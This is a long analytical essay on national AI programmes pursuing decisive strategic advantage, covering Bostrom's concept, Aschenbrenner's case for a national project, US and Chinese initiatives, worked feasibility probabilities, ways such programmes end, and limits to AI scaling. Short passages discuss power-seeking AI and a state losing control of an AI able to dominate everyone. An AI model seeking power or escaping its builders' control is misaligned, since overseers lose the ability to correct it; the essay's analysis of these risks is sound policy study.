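# How state AI programmes seeking decisive strategic advantage could end if the aim is out of reach

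## Decisive strategic advantage and the state programmes that seek it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might follow from AI that far exceeds human ability. Since 2024, several writers and a commission that advises the US Congress have argued that the United States should run a national programme to build very advanced AI before its rivals do. Most of the debate has concerned the dangers of such a programme succeeding, or of two programmes racing each other. A programme could also fail because the advantage it sought was out of its reach. It might then shut down, continue for years with little gain, or move its staff and computers to other work.

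### What the term covers

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" may be a project, a state or an AI system. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also treats domination as harder than destruction, since a state that can destroy its rivals may still be unable to rule them or to survive their retaliation.

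People often also describe weaker kinds of advantage as "winning". A side with an ordinary lead has better systems, but its rivals can still bargain, fight or catch up. A first-mover advantage is what a pioneer gains by arriving early, such as customers or the power to set standards, and it can be very large without threatening anyone's independence. A military edge helps a state win battles but does not necessarily let it decide what happens afterwards. In a 2025 analysis of the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to secure the governments it wanted.

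Mateusz adds a more extreme case, the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. A modern state could destroy them, but it could not impose its way of life on them without doing harm it would consider morally unacceptable. The example is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes, because no industrial country has much to gain from the island and none has tried very hard. It does show that Bostrom's definition leaves open what the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would be willing to do or sacrifice to dominate others.

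Bostrom pairs the idea of decisive strategic advantage with that of a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore one of several routes to a singleton. The holder would use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, and could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy" (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

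A state could also gain such an advantage through its AI programme and not use it to dominate others. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote him. Bostrom thinks that human governments hold back for reasons that might not restrain an artificial system, such as a reluctance to risk everything they have for a 50% chance of doubling it.

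### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most or all economically and militarily relevant cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work. AGI could lead to superintelligence through AI research. Tegmark (2024) argues in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and so could improve itself very quickly. This self-accelerating progress is commonly called an intelligence explosion.

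Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, opposes any race for AGI, yet on this point he agrees with those who want one. The speed of the explosion is less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows that superintelligence might develop slowly once AGI exists, leaving states and societies time to adapt. Speed matters to the strategic argument because a six-month lead is worth little if AI improves only modestly in that time.

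### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition against it had no clear superiority in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could have the same effect. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough. He thinks the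 leader could also disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a battle between armies, but poor evidence that it can bring domination in Bostrom's sense. Iraq is also one of Mateusz's examples of a war in which American superiority failed to produce the intended political result. Aschenbrenner's case needs more than a repeat of 1991, so it also depends on his claims about nuclear weapons and the speed of progress.

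From the military argument he moves to the question of who should be in charge. In *Situational Awareness*' *IV. The Project* he gives these reasons for government control:

- Private companies cannot protect their models against Chinese espionage. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the system itself, and any American lead would vanish.
- Superintelligence would be a weapon, and a democracy should not leave weapons of that power to a chief executive or a nonprofit board.
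- Commercial competition would push laboratories to rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project with a secure lead could spend part of it on safety.
- Only a government could assemble a coalition of democracies and enforce limits on everyone else's programmes.

He expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the state, into which the laboratories merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He dates the start of the project to 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to 2030. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He argues that governments react late and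 then all at once, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. An advisory committee followed Einstein's letter of 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of support, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

The analogy is open to doubt, because AI may prove to be more like electricity than like a bomb. Modern armed forces depend on electricity, steel and computing, but no government took over the whole of those industries to keep its military lead. States bought what they needed and kept secret the last few steps that turned a general product into a weapon. If AI is similar, a government could get most of what it wants by buying it. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file.

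This literature explains what a state would do with a decisive strategic advantage less clearly than why it should want one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", under which the holder could forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threat or by military action. Aschenbrenner prefers an offer made from strength, in which other countries would give up their own projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes the strategy, lists basic questions that remain open, including what level of AI the advantage would require and whether a state could win it by persuasion alone.

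Advocates also differ in how much they promise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, while Aschenbrenner has written of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems right for Aschenbrenner, who writes of complete dominance. But Amodei's phrase could describe much less, and a coalition that sought only superiority would have an easier goal.

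The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that can advise Congress but not bind it, took up the idea in its November 2024 annual report. It recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. To carry this out, it proposed that the executive branch be authorised to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Department give the relevant supplies its highest priority rating. Congress would fund the programme, the executive branch would direct it, and private firms would do much of the work, an arrangement close to Aschenbrenner's design.

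Tegmark replied within days that an AGI race is a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers. He accepts that the technology would be immensely powerful but denies that the state would wield that power. Mateusz raises a different doubt, that the United States might lack the time and resources to reach a decisive advantage even if control were no problem. The belief that it can reach one is the feasibility premise, which combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

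### What governments have set up

The US Genesis Mission comes closest to the Manhattan Project in its language. The executive order that created it, which Donald Trump signed in November 2025, compares the effort with the wartime project in urgency and ambition. The Secretary of Energy runs it under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. Its funding depends on what Congress appropriates, and AI and chip companies are partners. It is meant to join the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories into one platform, train AI models on those data, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The order lists fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Department of Energy's headline goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Genesis is clearly a state-led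 programme, since the government directs and funds it. Its stated aim is faster science, with national security among the benefits.

By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement that the companies carry out themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* places the accord in a policy of rejecting new regulation and keeping the United States ahead of China. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a reference to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

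On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and charged it with coordinating the federal government "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists the vice president and the defense secretary among its members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will also reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

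Clayton's explanation resembles the argument for a race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal, adding that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. The Force's work is much more modest. Its charter tells it to review AI risks and the government's systems for reporting incidents, and officials say it will leave the main job of managing risk to industry. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not act as an AI research laboratory, and press accounts of the charter mention no research budget. It must report within 120 days on risks, opportunities and the proper role of the federal government. That deadline falls on about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, and news coverage in November 2026 gave no sign that the report would come early.

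On 5 November the Department of Justice announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate prosecutions, guard American AI against misuse by foreign states and criminals, and serve as the department's contact with the Force. The law firm Bracewell writes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that its practical effect remains to be seen. Protecting American AI from foreign states is one function Aschenbrenner wanted a national project to serve, but he had in mind vetted staff and guarded data centres, whereas the task force is a law enforcement body.

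China's counterpart is the AI Plus policy. Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase in 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed plan in August 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates it among ministries and local governments. The plan calls for more public funding alongside long-term private capital. Its targets are for use, with adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 across science, industry, consumption, public services and government. By 2035, China is to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

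None of these is a programme for decisive strategic advantage. Genesis has public money and a director, but its goal is scientific. The Accord and the Force leave frontier development to private companies, and AI Plus aims at adoption. A state could build a secret programme, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would need quantities of chips and electricity that are hard to hide. According to the public record as of November 2026, the national project is still a proposal. This does not refute Aschenbrenner, because his dates are still a year or two away, and some of the existing pieces would be useful to a government that chose to assemble such a project. American leaders, including Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"), already speak of AI as a contest with a single winner.

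### Whether China is racing to AGI

Much of the argument for an American project rests on the belief that China will pursue AGI whatever the United States does. The Commission assumed this in its recommendation, and the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised its report for citing no evidence that the Chinese government intends to develop AGI for a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner's evidence is mainly about what China could do. By 2024 China had shown it could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which is widely used for AI. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected its spies to obtain American algorithms unless the laboratories improved their security. He writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he infers that Chinese leaders will mobilise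 once they see how powerful AI is becoming, and he advises Washington to plan on that assumption. Amodei also worries about China's capacity, arguing that even with AI systems no better than America's, it might direct more talent and capital to their military use.

There is some direct evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", a translation of a Chinese phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, have both named AGI as a goal, but company ambitions are a weak guide to state policy in both China and the United States.

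The opposing evidence is what the government has said and funded. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, AI was one major priority among many for the party, officials were mostly interested in particular applications, and talk of leading the world in AI fell well short of seeking to dominate it. Later events fit his reading. Xi Jinping stressed applications at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and AI Plus followed four months later. But a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason not to announce it, so published plans are limited evidence.

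The two positions can be reconciled. China may have had no programme for decisive advantage in 2025 but still be able to start one quickly, and an American project is among the most likely triggers. Mateusz warns that if the United States acts on the Commission's advice, it might start the race that the Commission believed it was responding to.

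## What must be true for the aim to be reachable, and how a programme ends when it is not

The feasibility premise, that a state's programme can reach a decisive strategic advantage, combines three claims:

- The capability claim: the state can build AI powerful enough for the purpose with the time, chips, electricity, data and researchers available to it.
- The lead claim: the state's lead over its rivals lasts long enough to be useful, or grows.
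- The conversion claim: the state can turn its lead into power that rivals cannot offset, whether by nuclear threats, alliances or technical countermeasures.

Mateusz divides the case for an American project differently. His "theoretical DSA-AI thesis" (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) is that some AI technology could give one of today's superpowers such an advantage. This thesis leaves open how hard the technology would be to build, so someone could accept it and still expect the work to take a century. His "practical DSA-AI thesis" is that the United States can build the technology under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. Advocates of a national project need the practical thesis, but evidence that superintelligence is possible in principle supports only the theoretical one.

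The practical thesis is close to the feasibility premise, but Mateusz considers rivals' reactions only later, when he asks whether racing is America's best bet. Those reactions also affect feasibility, since a rival that steals the system or starts its own project can erase the lead. The lead and conversion claims therefore have to hold even when rivals respond.

How powerful the AI must be also depends on how powerful rivals' AI is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. They think a decisive advantage might require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and regard it as an open question whether anyone could get that far ahead. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that, at some level, the leader can dominate anyone even one level behind. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, no technical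 target would guarantee the advantage, because a programme could reach the target with its rivals close behind.

### A worked probability

Suppose, for illustration only, that the capability claim has a probability of 0.7, the lead claim has a probability of 0.5 if the capability claim is true, and the conversion claim has a probability of 0.4 if both are true. The probability that the aim is reachable is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14.

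The remaining 0.86 is split among futures in which the state cannot build the AI (0.30), builds it but loses its lead (0.35), or keeps its lead but cannot turn it into a decisive advantage (0.21). So in about two thirds of the futures in which the aim is out of reach (0.56 out of 0.86), the state gets the AI it wanted without the advantage.

The 0.5 and the 0.4 are conditional on the earlier claims being true. Estimating each claim on its own and then multiplying would usually give a wrong answer, because the claims share causes. For instance, an intelligence explosion would make powerful AI easier to build and might also make the leader harder to catch. The table below assumes that an explosion has a probability of one half, and that the claims are independent of each other once it is known whether one happens.

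| | Explosion | No explosion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lead claim | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Conversion claim | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| All three claims | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Multiplying the three separate averages gives 0.08, while the correct figure is 0.14. Success in building the AI would be evidence of an explosion, raising its probability from 0.5 to about 0.71, and an explosion makes the other two claims more likely. Multiplying the averages could instead give too high a figure if AI that is easy to build is also easy to copy.

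Readers who share Aschenbrenner's view of short leads would consider the 0.5 and the 0.4 too low. They would mostly be uncertain about whether the state can build the AI at all. If the lead claim and the conversion claim are each given a probability of 0.9, the probability that the aim is reachable is 0.57. People who agree about the future of the technology can therefore disagree widely about the feasibility premise.

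### How many steps to use

Splitting a claim into smaller steps can make a forecast more careful, but it can also lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any uncertain step a very high probability. If a forecaster divides the capability claim into seven steps and gives each a cautious 0.8, the probability of the whole claim falls from 0.7 to 0.21. Each step would need a probability of about 0.95 to keep the whole claim at 0.7.

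Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. They concede that the low odds are "by construction", since almost any product of ten probabilities is small, but say they made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps and defined the steps broadly enough to cover alternative routes. Their target is also more demanding than a state's might be. It requires AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour, with cheap robots for the physical part, whereas a government could pay far more for AI that was useful in war.

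*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same method with six premises and estimates a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. A year after first publishing the argument, its author put the risk above 10%. The author warns that forecasters struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false, but adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

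The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends multiplying probabilities when forecasters do it carefully. He had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work, and a critic had called his estimate a bad case of the fallacy. He replies that estimates of what share of potential customers will buy are much better when people break the process into steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes an opposite bias, in which listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely.

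Three broad claims limit the downward bias, but they do not cover every route to dominance. A state might steal a rival's system after failing to build its own, or its rivals might collapse for unrelated reasons. The 0.14 is only the probability of reaching the aim by the route its advocates propose.

### Failure, plateau and redirection

If decisive strategic advantage is out of reach, the programme can fail, plateau or change its goal. Observers can tell these outcomes apart by whether the programme keeps its aim, whether its systems become more capable, and whether it keeps its staff, money and equipment.

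| | Aim | Capability | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Dropped, with no successor | May have risen or stalled | Dispersed |
| Plateau | Kept | Rises little over a long period | Kept |
| Redirection | Replaced | May rise or stall | Kept |
| Still under way | Kept | Rises | Kept |

A plateau is an ending only in a loose sense, since the programme may later fail, change its goal or resume progress. If a sponsor officially keeps the aim but cuts funding until the programme can no longer pursue it, the programme has failed.

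Evidence about the aim comes from founding documents, budget requests and the milestones managers report, and evidence about capability comes from tests that stay the same from year to year. Progress on these tests can slow without reaching a plateau. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a future in which progress stalls from one in which it slows. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 are about as capable as those of late 2025 and still need detailed prompting and checking. If it slows, the best systems keep improving in small steps and by 2030 handle well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. The paper finds the evidence too weak to rule out stalled, slowed, continued or accelerating progress.

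According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), capability could still grow during a marked slowdown as developers find new ways to integrate AI systems and turn them into products. A flat score for the underlying model would therefore not be enough to show that a military programme had stopped gaining capability.

In the "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. A state programme in that world would be on a plateau while its managers kept trying for general intelligence, and would be redirected once they moved its staff and computers to the narrow applications. The scenario concerns AI as a whole, but one programme can also stall while its rivals advance, perhaps because its best researchers have left.

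### Which false claim leads to which ending

If the capability claim is false, progress will probably plateau first, and the programme may then fail or be redirected once its sponsor loses patience. Mateusz suggests that a project might drift towards bounded, tool-like AI because such systems are more useful or profitable. He also considers a new "AI winter", in which funding and interest collapse. Disappointment with one line of research could then damage others that experts considered more promising.

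If the lead claim is false, the programme may never reach a plateau. AI improves on both sides, so managers can report real progress every year while the advantage they promised gets no closer. The aim can survive for a long time because each side can hope that its next system will open a gap. Mateusz compares this to the Cold War, in which neither superpower dared to strike first and the two competed through proxy wars and displays of force. Redirection may be hard to see from outside, because a programme founded to dominate a rival could shift to trying to avoid being dominated, with the same staff doing much the same work.

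If the conversion claim is false, the state has a clear lead but cannot use it to dominate. Nuclear deterrence is the most obvious obstacle, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could preserve deterrence even against superintelligence. Mateusz imagines a United States that could win a war against China and its partners only with sizable losses, or that had a stronger bargaining position but still had to compromise. Such a lead is still worth having, so the sponsor would be more likely to redirect the programme to ordinary military, economic and diplomatic uses than to close it.

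In some futures, therefore, very capable AI would give no one a decisive advantage. A programme could produce better medicines, weapons and software than any before it and still fall short of the state's aim. Its AI could also still be dangerous. Mateusz notes that a system might be able to destabilise civilisation but not to reliably change the world order in one country's favour.

### Hard cases

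Suppose a programme builds the AI it set out to build, but five years late, when its rivals have comparable systems. The capability claim was false because it included a time limit. But the programme still has its aim and its staff, and its systems have improved, so when it reaches its target it has neither failed nor reached a plateau. How it ends depends on what the sponsor does next, and redirection is likely because the AI is useful. If the rivals are instead even later, the sponsor was wrong only about the date, and the decisive advantage may still be within reach.

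Managers can also claim success by lowering the target. A state might fund a programme to dominate all rivals, then announce ten years later that it has succeeded because the country's models are the best in the world. This is redirection, even if nobody has announced a change, because the programme has kept its resources but its goal is now an ordinary lead. To detect it, an observer has to compare the claim with the original target, which is difficult when the founding documents define that target only as "winning" or "leadership".

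Civilian products may outlast the programme that created them. Mateusz expects that inventions made on the way to a plateau could find other uses, and mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and coding assistants as AI products that already have a large effect on science and technology. If the state disbands its team and companies go on selling the tools, the programme has failed, even if the tools are valuable. If the state keeps the team and its data centres and assigns them to medical research, it has redirected the programme. Many real cases would fall between these two, and are best classified by where most of the staff and computing power went.

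### Endings with other causes

A programme can also end before anyone learns whether its aim was reachable. A rival might sabotage it or go to war to stop it. The government might sign a treaty or halt the work for safety reasons, or the people in charge might lose control of the AI. Whether the aim was reachable then depends on whether the programme would have reached it if the event had not happened.

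Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide their forecast in a similar way. Five of their steps concern technology and industry, from inventing the algorithms to building enough chips and power stations. The other five concern events that could derail the work: regulation, war, pandemics, economic depression, and delay caused by AI itself, for example when an advanced system warns people to slow down. The probabilities of the technical and industrial steps multiply to about 1%, and the chance of avoiding every derailment is about 38%. Most of their pessimism therefore comes from doubts about the technology and its cost, which is not visible in the combined figure of 0.4%.

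A programme's progress can make some of these events more likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about an AI race, frequently saw states that had fallen behind start a conflict to prevent a rival from locking in its dominance, even after strong efforts to make the AI safe. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so the game is limited evidence about governments. A state that attacks for this reason must think the rival's programme might succeed, and such a war would not show that the aim was out of reach.

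Sabotage is harder to classify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list sabotage and model theft among the reasons to doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. If any leading programme would face sabotage it could not stop, the lead claim is false and the aim was infeasible from the start. If saboteurs succeeded once, by luck, against a programme that would otherwise have kept its lead, the ending is little evidence about whether the aim was feasible. The same distinction applies to war.

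Loss of control differs from a technical failure because the AI may be powerful enough to dominate everyone, including the state that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls the AI, and that an intelligence explosion would make control harder to keep. Such an explosion would do the most to make the capability claim true, but it could also prevent the state from benefiting.

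A treaty or a safety halt can leave the staff and equipment in place, so from outside it may look like a plateau. The best evidence for telling them apart is the programme's record before the decision. If its systems were still improving on schedule, the treaty or halt probably explains why progress stopped. If progress had already stalled for several years, officials may have used safety or diplomacy as a dignified way to end a programme they no longer believed in.

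## How AI progress could run into diminishing returns

The capability claim can be false even if AI never reaches a hard limit, because each improvement may need more money, electricity or time than the last, until the state runs out. Developers have improved AI by using more computing power, or "compute", and by finding better software, which here includes algorithms, data and training methods. Returns to both can diminish.

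### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text. Its error, which researchers call loss, measures how far off the predictions are. Some of the error is irreducible, because nothing can predict every word of a text. The rest falls as a power of the compute that goes into training:

reducible error = k × C^(−a)

A power law relating error to compute has the form error = kC^(−a), where C is the compute, k is a constant that depends on the algorithms and data, and a is a small positive number. Under this law, halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If a = 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by only 11 per cent.

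Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) takes this exponent from a 2020 OpenAI study, in which error fell from 6 to 3 as compute rose about a millionfold. The study's exponents also imply that halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data, or 8,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 2022 Chinchilla study found a curve that flattens even faster than a power law. *The Scaling Paradox* treats this as worse scaling, but the curve would flatten in the same way if some of the error were impossible to remove.

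Better algorithms lower k. The essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that each year compute grew fourfold and algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute therefore grew twelvefold a year, a rate that would halve the error about every five and a half years if a = 0.05, compared with ten years from extra compute alone. But these algorithms have not changed a, so with any given algorithm, halving the error still takes a million times more compute. The human mind needs far less text than a language model does, which suggests that methods with better scaling exist. Finding one could suddenly make existing data centres much more productive.

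### Why error is not the same as useful capability

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With a = 0.05, each step would lower the error by less than a fifth, yet users saw a clear leap each time. One reason is that the error is an average over all words, most of which are easy to predict, so a small improvement in the average can come from getting the hard words right, such as those in the last line of a proof.

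The risk of error also adds up over long tasks. An AI agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at every step will finish a 69-step task about half the time. If the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, it will finish a 138-step task about half the time. A mistake in a task is not the same as an error in predicting text, but a modest technical gain could similarly double the length of the jobs an AI can do.

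Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used to measure capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Models gain about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and this rate has been nearly constant over many orders of magnitude, although data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. If every point is worth the same, returns seem to diminish, since each further 15 points require ten times as much compute. If capability is instead the exponential of the index, which fits the data equally well, 1 per cent more compute brings 6.5 per cent more capability, and returns increase.

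Commercial value could also grow faster than the technical scores. Forethought points out in its essay that AI able to replace more than half of human labour might justify enormous costs. For a state seeking dominance, the relevant metric is what its AI can do against a rival, and nobody has measured a scaling law for that.

### Chips, electricity, data and money

Scaling can continue only while developers can keep multiplying their inputs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest training runs would take up a growing share of the world's chips until they needed all of them. Longer runs could only delay this limit.

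A government could raise the share at once by pooling the chips that private firms own. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and about 500 times as much as the largest run known at the time. They assumed that the government starts the project, consolidates private compute and spends a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project (0.4 per cent, or $122 billion a year today) or the Apollo programme (0.8 per cent, or $244 billion).

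This figure comes from two calculations. The first assumes an Apollo-sized budget for three years, with 80 per cent spent on hardware, chips that offer 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, and a run of 100 days at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. It gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The second extrapolates the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gives the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

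In the second calculation, the project might also add little new hardware. American buyers were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, nearly the whole Apollo-sized budget. Much of the gain would therefore come from pooling, in one organisation, chips that firms were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is worth about one year.

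The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho expect a government to build capacity much faster, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first. They conclude that chips would be a tighter limit than electricity. Private firms are less able than a government to override opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026.

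The estimate is also generous to the project because it assumes ample money and political support and leaves out the effect of such a large order on chip prices. A war over Taiwan could create the political will for a national project while cutting off its supply of chips. Berg and Ho also warn that developers normally test their methods at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and that these tests take time. Extra money can do little to shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last.

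Data are harder to count, because developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress cannot be repeated, because filtering the junk out of a collection of web text helps only once. Data for later stages of training are easier to expand, and AI could help make them, for example by designing exercises that a computer can mark. Other researchers think data will not become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same text. The supply of data is probably least secure for tasks whose results are slow or hard to check, including much of military and political planning.

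### A jump followed by slower growth

A crash programme can raise spending quickly, but it cannot keep raising it at the same rate. Suppose its budget is constant and, as Berg and Ho assume, each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year. If the first year's purchases count as 1, the total stock is 2.3 after two years, 4.0 after three and 6.2 after four. The stock grows by 130 per cent in the second year, 73 per cent in the third and 55 per cent in the fourth, and the growth rate keeps falling towards 30 per cent. The growth rate falls sooner if old chips wear out.

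The early lead over the previous trend can then disappear. If the trend was fourfold growth a year, a project two years ahead of it has sixteen times as much compute as the trend would have given. If the project's compute only doubles each year after that, the old trend would catch up in four years. The old trend would probably slow too, since private firms also run out of chips and money. The project might therefore keep some of its gain.

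On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, sixteen times the compute adds about 18 points on the Epoch index. That is slightly more than the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. The gain is large but comes only once. Officials who mistook the first two years for a new trend would promise results that the later budget could not buy.

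### Research that gets harder

When growth in compute slows, progress depends more on software. Let A be the level of software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. A standard model of research is:

dA/dt = c × E^l × A^(1 − b)

E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent l describes how much extra effort speeds up research, and it is low if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers. The exponent b describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If all the researchers are human, progress at a steady percentage rate requires an ever larger workforce, as economists have found in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

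Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software means more research effort, so E is proportional to A:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + l − b)

The software improves at a speed proportional to A^(1 + l − b), and it has to improve by an amount proportional to A to double. The doubling time is therefore proportional to A^(b − l), so each doubling takes 2^(b − l) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if b = 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

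| | l = 0.7 | l = 1 | l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 1.23 times as long | Equally long | 0.87 times as long |
| Tenth doubling | 19.5 months | 3 months | 0.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 91 months | 30 months | 17 months |

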